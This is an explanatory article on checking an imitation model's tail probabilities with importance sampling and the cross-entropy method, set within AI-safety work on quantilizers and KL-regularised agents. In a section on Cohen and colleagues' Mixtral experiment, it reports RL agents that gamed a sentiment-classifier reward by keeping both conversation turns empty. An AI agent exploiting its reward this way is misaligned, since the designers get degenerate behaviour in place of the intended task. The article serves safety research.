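# Importance sampling and rare-event simulation for checking an imitator's tail probabilities

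## Why does it matter how often an imitator takes rare, high-scoring actions?

Importance sampling and rare-event simulation are statistical methods for estimating probabilities too small to measure by counting, such as the chance that a dam fails in a given year. They could also be used to check an imitator, a machine-learning model trained on records of human decisions to produce each action about as often as people do. Examples include language models trained on human text and driving models trained on recorded traffic.

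We can easily compare how often a model and people take common actions by having the model and some volunteers each make a few thousand decisions and counting the results. But we would learn very little from so few decisions about an action that people take once in a million. If the imitator acted on its own, an error in the probability of such a rare action would hardly matter, because it would seldom affect what the imitator did. The error matters much more once a designer adds a search for high-scoring actions among the imitator's outputs, because the search can multiply it a hundredfold.

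Let $x$ be the context in which someone acts and $D$ the distribution of contexts in use. $H(a|x)$ is the probability that a person takes action $a$ in context $x$, and $M(a|x)$ is the imitator's probability of the same action. The tail event $A$ is the set of actions that are unusual for people and also score highly under the agent's utility function. Its probability in context $x$ is $h(x)$ for people and $m(x)$ for the imitator, and averaging over $D$ gives the human rate $h$ and the imitator rate $m$. The overstatement ratio is $m/h$. Anyone with the model can compute $M(a|x)$, but the only way to learn about $H(a|x)$ is a human trial, in which one person faces one context and someone records what they do.

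The spread in $H(a|x)$ comes from what the description $x$ leaves out, such as who the person is or what they happened to think of first. If the situation were fully specified, the person might be close to certain to take one particular action, and a very good predictor would put nearly all its probability on that action. When an imperfect imitator puts probability on other actions, that probability may reflect the learning algorithm more than the person.

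### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a milder alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such a maximiser is prone to extreme actions that its utility function overrates. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might weight the actions open to the agent by how likely a human is to take them.

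Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out the definition. Call the base distribution $B$. Go down the list of actions from the highest utility until the base probability passed on the way reaches $q$. Every action above that threshold gets probability $Q(a) = B(a)/q$, the action at the threshold gets whatever probability is left, and everything below it gets zero. The remainder cannot exceed $B(a)/q$ either, since the actions down to and including the threshold hold at least $q$ of the base probability between them. So for every action

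$$Q(a) \le \frac{B(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm an action does that the utility function leaves out. Multiplying the inequality by $c(a)$ and summing over actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a B(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_B[c]}{q}.$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected harm of its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. This bound is useful because nobody needs to know the harm function $c$ to apply it. If people rarely do great harm by accident, an agent that quantilizes over their actions will also rarely do so, whatever the harm turns out to be.

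The derivation requires that $c$ is never negative. Carey also covers the case where the hidden term is a reward that averages at least $-k$ over the demonstrations and can be as high as $+b$ for some actions. The quantilizer's expected hidden reward is then guaranteed only to be at least $-k/q - b(1-q)/q$, which at $q = 0.01$ is $-100k - 99b$. The extra loss arises because frequent hidden benefits can offset a rare disaster in the human average, and the quantilizer may select the disaster without the benefits. A reader's comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay on building such agents, adds that the guarantee fails if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. A finite average cost under the base distribution is actually enough, but a designer who cannot cap the cost of an action will struggle to show that the average is small.

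### The base is a learned model

Everything above is relative to $B$. Designers want $B$ to be $H$, because people are what they trust, but they have only $M$. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the natural construction is to train a generative model on human actions, sample from it $n$ times and return the highest-scoring sample. An action can be returned only if it was sampled, so its probability is at most $n$ times its probability under the model. This is the quantilizer bound with $n$ in place of $1/q$. The essay warns that harder filtering makes it more likely that something non-human appears among the samples and scores highest.

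Carey's experiments had the same gap between the base and the learned model. They used three altered video-game and control tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from the one the designer cared about. In one, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, but its true score depended on how far it travelled and how long it stayed up. Neural networks learned from 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human attempts at the three tasks. Carey notes that the theoretical guarantee could fail here either because the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, not the distribution itself, or because they only approximated its top fraction.

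In all three tasks, the reinforcement-learning agents gamed the explicit reward and did badly on the true score, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The best quantilizer learned its behaviour from about 38 examples, one per cent of 3,835 attempts. Average scores are also a poor guide to the tail, because a network could take an action that no demonstrator ever took, and if it did so once in ten thousand steps, the average would barely change.

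Suppose that $q = 0.01$ and that people take a certain harmful, high-scoring action once in a million decisions. A quantilizer over true human behaviour would take it at most once in 10,000. If the imitator takes the action once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer over the imitator may take it once in 100. It reaches that rate if the action lies wholly inside the top one per cent, because the quantilizer then multiplies the action's probability by exactly 100. Drawing 100 samples from the imitator and keeping the best gives nearly the same result, since the chance that at least one sample is the harmful action is just under one in 100, and that action is then chosen if nothing outscores it.

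A $q$-quantilizer built on an imitator produces an event at a rate of at most $(m/h)\cdot h/q$, where $m$ is the imitator's rate and $h$ is the human rate. If the imitator overstates the human rate by a factor of 100, designers who believe they are running a 0.01-quantilizer over human behaviour have only the guarantee of a 0.0001-quantilizer for this event.

According to one reply to the essay, the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety is probably fairly unimportant compared with the possibility that the training distribution is itself unsafe. That may be right for a model trained on the open internet. It is less convincing when the designers have reason to trust the demonstrators, because most of the remaining risk then comes from the imitator's own errors.

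### What fitting human data penalises

One might expect training to remove an error of this size. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to give high probability to what people did. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. In a single context, with human behaviour in place of the finite data set, that divergence is

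$$\mathrm{KL}(H\|M) = \sum_a H(a|x)\,\log\frac{H(a|x)}{M(a|x)}.$$

Each term is weighted by the human probability of the action. The term grows without limit if people take an action and the model's probability for it shrinks towards zero, but it is zero for any action people never take, whatever probability the model gives it. As a result, a model fitted this way tends to cover all the behaviour in the data but also to add behaviour that nobody has observed, as *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) described. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) likewise finds that maximum likelihood places no direct constraint on a model outside the observed data.

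Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the model puts on non-human actions must come from human ones. This constrains the model indirectly, but very weakly. Suppose the imitator copies people perfectly except that it puts a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability on actions people never take. Then $\mathrm{KL}(H\|M) = -\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the penalty is about 0.0001 nats per decision (a nat is the natural-log unit of information, about 1.44 bits). In the worked example, where people do take the action once in a million times, the penalty is about 0.00009 nats. If the losses on individual test decisions have a standard deviation of one nat, reducing the standard error of the average loss to 0.0001 nats takes a hundred million decisions.

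A record of 100,000 human decisions has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no instance of a one-in-a-million action, so the model's probability for that action comes from generalisation. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the result as hedging. A language model that cannot identify which words are impossible in a context keeps its expected loss down by giving every word some probability.

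Reversing the divergence would change the incentive, because $\mathrm{KL}(M\|H)$ weights each term by the model's own probability and is infinite if the model ever does something people never do. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued in *MixCE* that maximum likelihood only weakly penalises text no human would write, so they trained language models on a mixture of the two directions. The reverse direction requires the human probability of whatever the model generates, which is unknown, and anyone who wants to check a tail faces the same obstacle. Their workaround gives extra weight to words in the human data to which the model already assigns high probability. Human judges preferred the resulting text when it was sampled without further filtering. However, the method still learns only from human samples and never tests an action that the model produces and people do not.

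LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured how large the error gets in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. They trained a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language to be learned, so that every sequence had a known true probability. They then trained new models on a million samples of this artificial language. On 500,000 held-out sequences, the new models assigned too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sequences. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues corrupted the held-out sequences with up to 30 random edits each. The model they tested gave heavily corrupted sequences too much probability, even after training on 30 million samples. More data reduced the shortfall on genuine sequences, but the improvement levelled off. The distortion was also greater for more predictable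 languages, so it may be a larger problem when an imitator learns from people who nearly always do the same thing.

These models were small by current standards, but the learners and the target were the same kind of network, which should have made the task easier than learning from people. The models gave too little probability to rare sequences that belonged to the language and too much to sequences that did not. A tail event can contain both kinds of action, so we can't tell from theory alone whether $m/h$ is above or below one.

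Studies of simulated human behaviour support the same conclusion. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, asked leading language models to predict the behaviour of 200 users of the Kuaishou video platform, using three months of logs with 2.12 million interactions. The models consistently overestimated how likely users were to act at all, but missed the less common behaviours that distinguish one user from another. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, compared language models with human subjects across nine published experiments in operations management and found that the distributions of responses often diverged, even for strong models. Both studies tested general-purpose models rather than purpose-built imitators, and a sample of 200 users is far too small to reveal a one-in-a-million action.

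### Closeness to an imitator and closeness to people

The quantilizer belongs to a wider family of agents that trade a score against distance from a base distribution. Let an agent choose a distribution $P$ to maximise its expected score minus a penalty proportional to the Rényi divergence

$$D_\alpha(P\|B) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(a)}{B(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

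As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, this becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $P(a)/B(a)$, and the best $P$ is a quantilizer. As $\alpha$ goes to 1, it becomes the KL divergence, and the best $P$ multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the score. The KL version is the widely used one. Developers fine-tune a language model to earn a higher reward through reinforcement learning (RL), and use a KL penalty to keep it near the original predictive model.

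A KL penalty limits an average, so it allows some actions to become far more likely than a quantilizer would. Making an event of base probability $p$ certain requires a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ nats. For the harmful action in the worked example, this is 13.8 nats if the base is true human behaviour and 9.2 if it is the imitator. An agent limited to 10 nats could therefore take the action every time if the base is the imitator, but not if it is the human distribution.

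*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to an imitation of a trusted policy and still diverge infinitely from the trusted policy itself. Let $\tau$ be the trusted policy, $\beta$ the imitation and $\pi$ the agent's policy. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, both $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta)$ can be at most $\varepsilon$ while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$ is infinite. The proof uses a coin that never lands heads under $\tau$ but lands heads with probability $\varepsilon/2$ (or one half, if $\varepsilon$ is above 1) under both $\beta$ and $\pi$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)$ is zero because the two policies are identical, and $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta)$ is $-\log(1-\varepsilon/2)$, which is below $\varepsilon$. But $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$ is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the trusted policy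 never does. Training controls $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\beta)$ and the fine-tuning penalty controls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)$, but neither controls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$, which is the one that matters for safety.

The coin flip shows only that the failure is possible, but the main theorem gives a reason to expect it, at least from an idealised imitator. This imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable predictor of human actions and halves a predictor's prior weight for each extra bit of program length. Suppose an event $E$ has never happened. Each predictor has a twin program that makes identical predictions until $E$ occurs and from then on predicts near-optimal pursuit of the agent's utility function. The twin is longer by $\Delta$ bits, roughly the length of code needed to describe the event, the utility function and a target level of success, so its prior weight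 is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Past data cannot separate the two because their predictions have always agreed. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore still assigns at least that share of its probability to near-optimal pursuit of the utility function. An agent can then switch to that behaviour with at most about $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence from the imitator, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way.

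The size of the training set does not appear in this bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They say the main limitation of their negative results is that real networks are not Solomonoff inductors.

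Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, the base version of Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned a reward based on how positive a separate classifier judged each student reply to be. The same Mixtral model was also the agent's base policy, and the agent's design limited its total divergence from that policy to a fixed budget for each 256-token conversation (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

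The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. With 20 nats an agent could keep both sides silent, while with 10 nats it managed this only some of the time. The 20-nat agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more rewards. Agents used most of their nats in the first few turns, after which silence was the predictable continuation and used almost none. When the conversation was twice as long but the total number of nats stayed the same, empty turns were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the unmodified base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' 84.7 per cent of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 88.7 per cent.

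The experiment leaves part of the theory untested. The theorem relies on a policy being simple because it is optimal. Silence was simple and probably the best policy available for this reward, but its optimality was not what made it simple. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues proposed an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet knew how to build a practical version.

For present purposes, the human side of the comparison is the weakest part. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 would feature a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, and they conclude that the agent was much further from human behaviour than from the model. This is a reasonable guess about $h$, though Mixtral learned from text in which transcripts with missing lines may be less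 rare than such teachers. Nobody ran human trials to test it. Confirming it by counting, with 95 per cent confidence, would require observing about 66,000 conversations and finding no such teacher in any of them.

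## How does importance sampling measure a rare event?

### The cost of counting

The obvious way to estimate a small probability $p$ is to draw $n$ independent samples and take the fraction that fall in the event. Statisticians call this plain Monte Carlo. Each sample either falls in the event or misses it, so it has variance $p(1-p)$, and the fraction has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event is wrong by only 0.000001, but nobody could calculate an overstatement ratio from it. For a rare event, as Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, point out, it is the ratio of the estimate to the true value that should be close to one. The useful measure is therefore the relative error, the standard deviation divided by $p$:

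$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{1}{p\,e^2}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of events, a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 events, however rare they are. If the human rate is $10^{-4}$, this takes a million human trials, which at ten minutes each is about 83 years of full-time work. If the rate is $10^{-6}$, it takes 100 million trials, or about 8,300 years.

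A smaller study will often record no events, but this still gives an upper limit on the rate. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no events in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$, because $\log 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$. So after $n$ trials without an event, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons, quotes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

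Showing that the human rate $h$ is below $10^{-4}$ takes 30,000 trials without an event, and showing that it is below $10^{-6}$ takes three million. That is about 33 times fewer trials than measuring the rate to within 10 per cent, but it gives only an upper bound on $h$. Suppose an imitator takes the action at a rate $m$ of once in 10,000 decisions, and three million people have never taken it. Then $h$ is probably below $10^{-6}$, and the overstatement ratio $m/h$ is above 100. But an event-free record could not prove that an imitator is accurate, because $h$ might be anything down to zero and $m/h$ would have no upper limit.

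### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing from a distribution in which the event is common and then correcting for the change. Let $T(a)$ be the target, the distribution whose tail we want to measure. It could be $M(a|x)$ or $H(a|x)$. Let $g(a)$ be the proposal, the distribution that supplies the samples. The proposal must give some probability to every action in $A$ that the target can produce. Multiplying and dividing by $g(a)$ then gives

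$$p = \sum_{a\in A} T(a) = \sum_{a\in A} g(a)\,\frac{T(a)}{g(a)} = \mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathbf{1}_A(a)\,w(a)\big], \qquad w(a)=\frac{T(a)}{g(a)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A(a)$ is 1 if the action is in $A$ and 0 if not. The ratio $w(a)$ is the importance weight. If the proposal makes an action 1,000 times more likely than the target does, each appearance of that action counts as a thousandth of an event.

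The estimate is the average of the weighted events over $n$ draws from the proposal:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}_A(a_i)\,w(a_i).$$

By the identity above, every term in this sum has expectation $p$, so the average does too. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any sample size and any permitted proposal, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the study would be exactly right. A single study may still be far off, and how far depends on the variance:

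$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathbf{1}_A(a)\,w(a)^2\big] - p^2\Big).$$

Importance sampling requires drawing samples from the proposal and computing the weight of each one (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). Both are feasible for an imitator such as a language model. The model gives a probability for each token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole output. A modified copy of the model can serve as the proposal, and we can calculate its probabilities in the same way.

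Investigators can't apply importance sampling to people's actions. They can't make a person choose actions according to $g$, and even if they could, the weight would contain the unknown $H(a|x)$. They do control which contexts people face, so they can apply importance sampling to the contexts.

Some models give probabilities only up to an unknown constant factor. Dividing the weighted count of events by the sum of all the weights cancels the constant, but it limits the precision in a way that ordinary importance sampling does not. Owen shows that the best proposal for this version puts half its draws in the event. The variance of a single draw is then about $4p^2$ for a rare event of probability $p$, so a relative error of 10 per cent takes at least 400 draws.

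### The zero-variance proposal

The variance formula also tells us what an ideal proposal would be. The variance is zero if every draw contributes the same amount to the sum, which requires a proposal that always lands in $A$ and gives every action there the same weight. Only one distribution does this, the target conditioned on the event:

$$g^*(a) = \frac{T(a)}{p}\ \text{ for } a\in A, \qquad g^*(a)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

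Every draw from $g^*$ has weight $T(a)/g^*(a) = p$, so a single draw would give the exact answer if an investigator could compute its weight. Computing it requires $g^*(a)$, whose formula includes $p$. The investigator could draw from $g^*$ without knowing $p$ by sampling from the target and discarding draws outside the event. But each sample kept would take about $1/p$ draws, as in plain Monte Carlo, and its weight would still be unknown.

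The ideal is useful as something to approximate. Chatterjee and Diaconis trace it to Kahn and Marshall, and *Importance sampling*, a chapter of lecture notes, recommends looking for a proposal that is close to proportional to the target inside the event. Dividing the variance formula by $p^2$ gives the cost of missing the ideal:

$$n\,e^2 = \sum_{a\in A}\frac{g^*(a)^2}{g(a)} - 1.$$

The right-hand side is the $\chi^2$ divergence of $g^*$ from $g$, as Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond exponential tilting*. It is zero when $g = g^*$. For plain Monte Carlo, where the proposal is the target itself, it equals $1/p - 1$. A proposal therefore saves samples only to the extent that it resembles the target's behaviour within the rare event, however well it matches the target elsewhere.

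### A worked example

Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable. The chance that it exceeds 4 is $p = 3.17\times10^{-5}$, about one in 32,000. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate $p$ with a relative error of 10 per cent.

Now take as the proposal a normal with the same standard deviation but mean $\mu$. Haugh (2017), in *Further Variance Reduction Methods*, uses this proposal and gives the weight

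$$w(z) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{e^{-(z-\mu)^2/2}} = e^{-\mu z+\mu^2/2}.$$

With $\mu = 4$, half of the draws exceed 4. A draw at 4 counts as $e^{-8}$, or 0.000335, of an event, and a draw at 5 counts as 0.000006.

To find the number of draws needed, we calculate the second moment, $\mathbb{E}_g[\mathbf{1}_A w^2]$. One of the two factors of $w$ turns the proposal's density back into the target's, leaving

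$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathbf{1}_A w^2\big] = \int_4^\infty e^{-\mu z+\mu^2/2}\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = e^{\mu^2}\int_4^\infty \frac{e^{-(z+\mu)^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = e^{\mu^2}\,P(Z>4+\mu).$$

The middle step completes the square in the exponent. For $\mu=4$ the result is $e^{16}\times P(Z>8)$, which is $8.89\times10^{6}\times 6.22\times10^{-16} = 5.53\times10^{-9}$. Dividing by $p^2 = 1.003\times10^{-9}$ gives 5.51, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.51 per draw. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore needs $4.51/0.01$, or about 450 draws, which is one seven-thousandth of the number plain Monte Carlo needs.

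Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by a larger factor when the event is rarer. With a threshold of 2, which a standard normal exceeds 2.3 per cent of the time, *Rare event computation in deterministic chaotic systems using genealogical particle analysis* (2015) found that a shifted normal reduces the relative error by a factor of a little over 4, so it needs about 18 times fewer samples for the same error. Haugh uses a threshold of 25, where plain Monte Carlo would need about $3\times10^{137}$ draws to produce one event on average. Ten million draws from a normal centred at 25 gave a 95 per cent interval of $3.053$ to $3.074\times10^{-138}$ for the probability. By the formula above, about 3,000 draws would have been enough for a relative error of 10 per cent.

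*Safe Start* (2026) describes the general aim as reducing the variance of a single sample from order $p$ to roughly order $p^2$, so that the required sample size depends only logarithmically on $p$. The shifted normal achieves this, but the number of draws it needs still rises slowly, from 450 at a threshold of 4 to 3,000 at 25. Li and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs for a wide class of rare events. They explain that most of the target's tail probability lies in a thin strip just beyond the threshold, which gets thinner as the threshold rises. The shifted normal keeps its original width, so a smaller share of its draws lands in the strip.

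A proposal with a better shape needs far fewer draws. *Importance sampling* estimates the same probability, $P(Z>4)$, by adding 4 to an exponential variable with mean 1. Every draw lands above the threshold, and about 150 draws give a relative error of 10 per cent. Owen also lists a version in which the mean of the exponential is one divided by the threshold, here 0.25. A single draw from this version has a relative error of about 10 per cent, because the normal distribution above 4 is very nearly an exponential with that mean. This proposal is almost $g^*$. We can write it down only because we have a formula for the normal density and know how it behaves in the tail, and nobody has such a description of an imitator's tail.

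### Choosing where to sample

With a single normal variable, the proposal should clearly move towards the threshold. The right direction is less obvious in an example from Owen with ten variables. A software project has ten tasks, some of which cannot start until others finish. The planned schedule is 15 days, but each task takes a random, exponentially distributed time, and the aim is to estimate the probability that the project takes more than 70 days. This happened twice in 10,000 plain simulations, which suggests a probability of $2\times10^{-4}$.

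The average project took about 18 days, so Owen first tried a proposal that made every task four times as long. The 10,000 weighted simulations were only as informative as about five equally weighted ones, and no other common multiplier worked well either. Owen solved this by lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 simulations, this gave a probability of $3.2\times10^{-5}$, which showed that the plain estimate had been six times too high. The relative error was about 1 per cent, and the variance fell by a factor of about 1,200.

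Owen could find the critical path by looking at the project plan. An imitator's output may be hundreds of tokens long and has no such plan, so an investigator would need to search for a good proposal distribution automatically, for example with the cross-entropy method.

Even with one variable, moving the proposal too far or in the wrong direction can remove the whole benefit. The second-moment formula gives the cost of any centre $\mu$ for the event $Z>4$:

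| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws above 4 | Draws for 10 per cent relative error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 370 million |
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 1 in 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |
| 9 | 99.99997% | 92 million |

The best centre is about 4.12, which needs only a few draws fewer than 4. Small errors in the centre add relatively few draws, since centres of 3 and 5 both need fewer than 1,000. But a centre of 8 still needs about a third as many draws as plain Monte Carlo, and a centre of 9 needs 29 times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

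The proposals centred at 8 and 9 do badly even though almost every draw lands in the event. About 90 per cent of the target's probability above 4 lies between 4 and 4.5, but a normal centred at 8 puts only one draw in 5,000 there. A typical draw, near 8, has a weight of about $10^{-14}$ and adds almost nothing to the estimate. A draw just above 4 has a weight close to 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of these rare draws occur. With 450 draws from this proposal, there is a more than 90 per cent chance that none falls between 4 and 4.5, and in that case the estimate is far too low.

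## How is the imitator's own rate of rare actions measured?

The imitator's rate $m$ is much easier to measure than $h$, the other rate in the overstatement ratio $m/h$. If an imitator chooses from a short list of actions, investigators can add up its probabilities for the actions in the tail event, without sampling. Longer outputs are too numerous for this. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs, so investigators have to sample, either from the model itself or from an altered copy used as a proposal.

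Sampling is often cheap enough for plain counting. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, timed two language models on a single graphics processor. GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, took 0.0046 seconds per ten-token output, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion, took 0.05 seconds. At those speeds, measuring a rate with a relative error of 10 per cent takes the following times:

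| Imitator's rate | Outputs needed | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 77 minutes | 14 hours |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 5 days | 58 days |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 15 years | 159 years |

The imitator in the earlier example takes a harmful action once in 10,000 decisions, which is often enough for investigators to measure the rate by counting. The same number of human trials would take decades. Counting becomes impractical when the action is rarer, the model is larger or the required precision is higher. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* gives an example in which estimating a one-in-a-million probability with a relative error of 1 per cent takes 10 billion draws. Even GPT-2 Small would need about a year and a half to produce that many.

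### The cross-entropy method

Importance sampling needs far fewer draws, given a good proposal distribution. The cross-entropy method automates the search for one. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, is a standard introduction and presents the method as a tool for both rare-event simulation and optimisation.

The investigator first chooses a family of proposals $g_v$ with one or more adjustable settings $v$. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes that the investigator should be able to compute the probability of any outcome under each proposal and draw samples from it fairly easily. The investigator also needs a score $S(a)$ to define the event $A$, which contains every action with $S(a)\ge\gamma$.

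The ideal proposal $g^*$ is the imitator's distribution conditioned on the event. The method looks for the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g^*\|g_v)=\sum_{a\in A} g^*(a)\log g^*(a)-\sum_{a\in A} g^*(a)\log g_v(a).$$

The first sum does not depend on $v$, and $g^*(a)$ is $M(a|x)$ divided by the constant $m(x)$. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising $\sum_{a\in A}M(a|x)\log g_v(a)$. This is an average over the imitator's actions, so it can be estimated by importance sampling from whatever proposal is currently in use. At the start, however, no sample is likely to fall in $A$, so the method begins with an easier event and makes it harder in rounds:

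1. Draw a batch of actions from the current proposal. In the first round this is the imitator itself.
2. Sort the actions by score and set a temporary threshold that only the top few per cent of the batch reach. If this threshold is above $\gamma$, use $\gamma$ instead. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), which applied the method to simulated traffic, usually kept between 1 and 20 per cent.
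3. Give each action that reaches the threshold its importance weight, $w(a)=M(a|x)/g(a)$, where $g$ is the current proposal.
4. Refit the proposal by choosing the $v$ that maximises the sum of $w(a)\log g_v(a)$ over those actions.
5. Repeat until the threshold equals $\gamma$ and the proposal has been refitted to the event itself. Then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and calculate the usual importance sampling estimate.

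*Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) gives the same refitting rule, which amounts to maximum-likelihood training on the weighted high-scoring samples. Maximum likelihood tends to cover everything in the data and add extra behaviour. This is a weakness in an imitator but suits a proposal, because a proposal that misses part of the event can ruin the estimate, while one that produces extra actions only wastes samples.

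### Two rounds by hand

Suppose an imitator of human traders places ten orders, each independently large with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of large orders, and the rare event is a score of six or more. The exact probability of this event is 0.000147, or about one in 6,800. Under each proposal in the family, each order is independently large with probability $v$, so the imitator corresponds to $v=0.1$. For this family, the refitting rule sets the new $v$ to the weighted average score of the retained draws, divided by ten.

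In this example, each batch contains 1,000 draws and the threshold marks the top 5 per cent. To make the arithmetic reproducible, we assume that each score occurs its expected number of times, rounded to a whole number.

In the first round, 57 draws have three large orders, 11 have four and one has five. The fiftieth-highest score is three, so the method sets the threshold at three and keeps all 69 of these draws. Their weights are all 1 because they came from the imitator. Their average score is $(57\times3+11\times4+5)/69=3.19$, so the new $v$ is 0.32.

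In the second round, the draws come from $v=0.32$, and the fiftieth-highest score is six. The temporary threshold has reached the event. A draw with $k$ large orders now has weight $(0.1/0.32)^k\,(0.9/0.68)^{10-k}$:

| Large orders | Draws | Weight of each draw | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 0.00286 | 0.1372 |
| 7 | 13 | 0.00067 | 0.0088 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.00016 | 0.0003 |

The total weight is 0.1463 and the weighted average score is 6.06, so the final proposal has $v=0.606$. About 65 per cent of its draws fall in the event, and about 250 draws are enough for a relative error of 10 per cent. With the 2,000 draws used in the search, the total is about 2,250, compared with 680,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

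The weights keep $v$ at about 0.606 in further rounds. An unweighted average would have given 0.627 in the second round, which is only a little higher, but further unweighted rounds would keep raising $v$ towards 1, because the retained draws always have a higher average score than the batch they came from. Nearly every draw would then have nine or ten large orders, and actions with exactly six, which make up 94 per cent of the event's probability under the imitator, would almost disappear from the sample.

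### Where the search stalls

The example works because three large orders are a step towards six, but many events have no intermediate steps. If the score is 1 when an agent deletes important data and 0 otherwise, every draw in the first batch will probably score 0. In that case all the draws tie for the top 5 per cent, so the method keeps the whole batch and refitting returns the imitator unchanged.

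Yang and colleagues describe a perfect score, which would give the probability that the event eventually happens for each partly written output. Computing this means summing over all possible continuations, and for an empty output the result is the probability the investigator wants in the first place. Training a second model to predict the score is no easier, since it needs examples of the event and plain sampling yields only one per $1/m(x)$ outputs. In practice, investigators must find a substitute that rises as the event gets closer.

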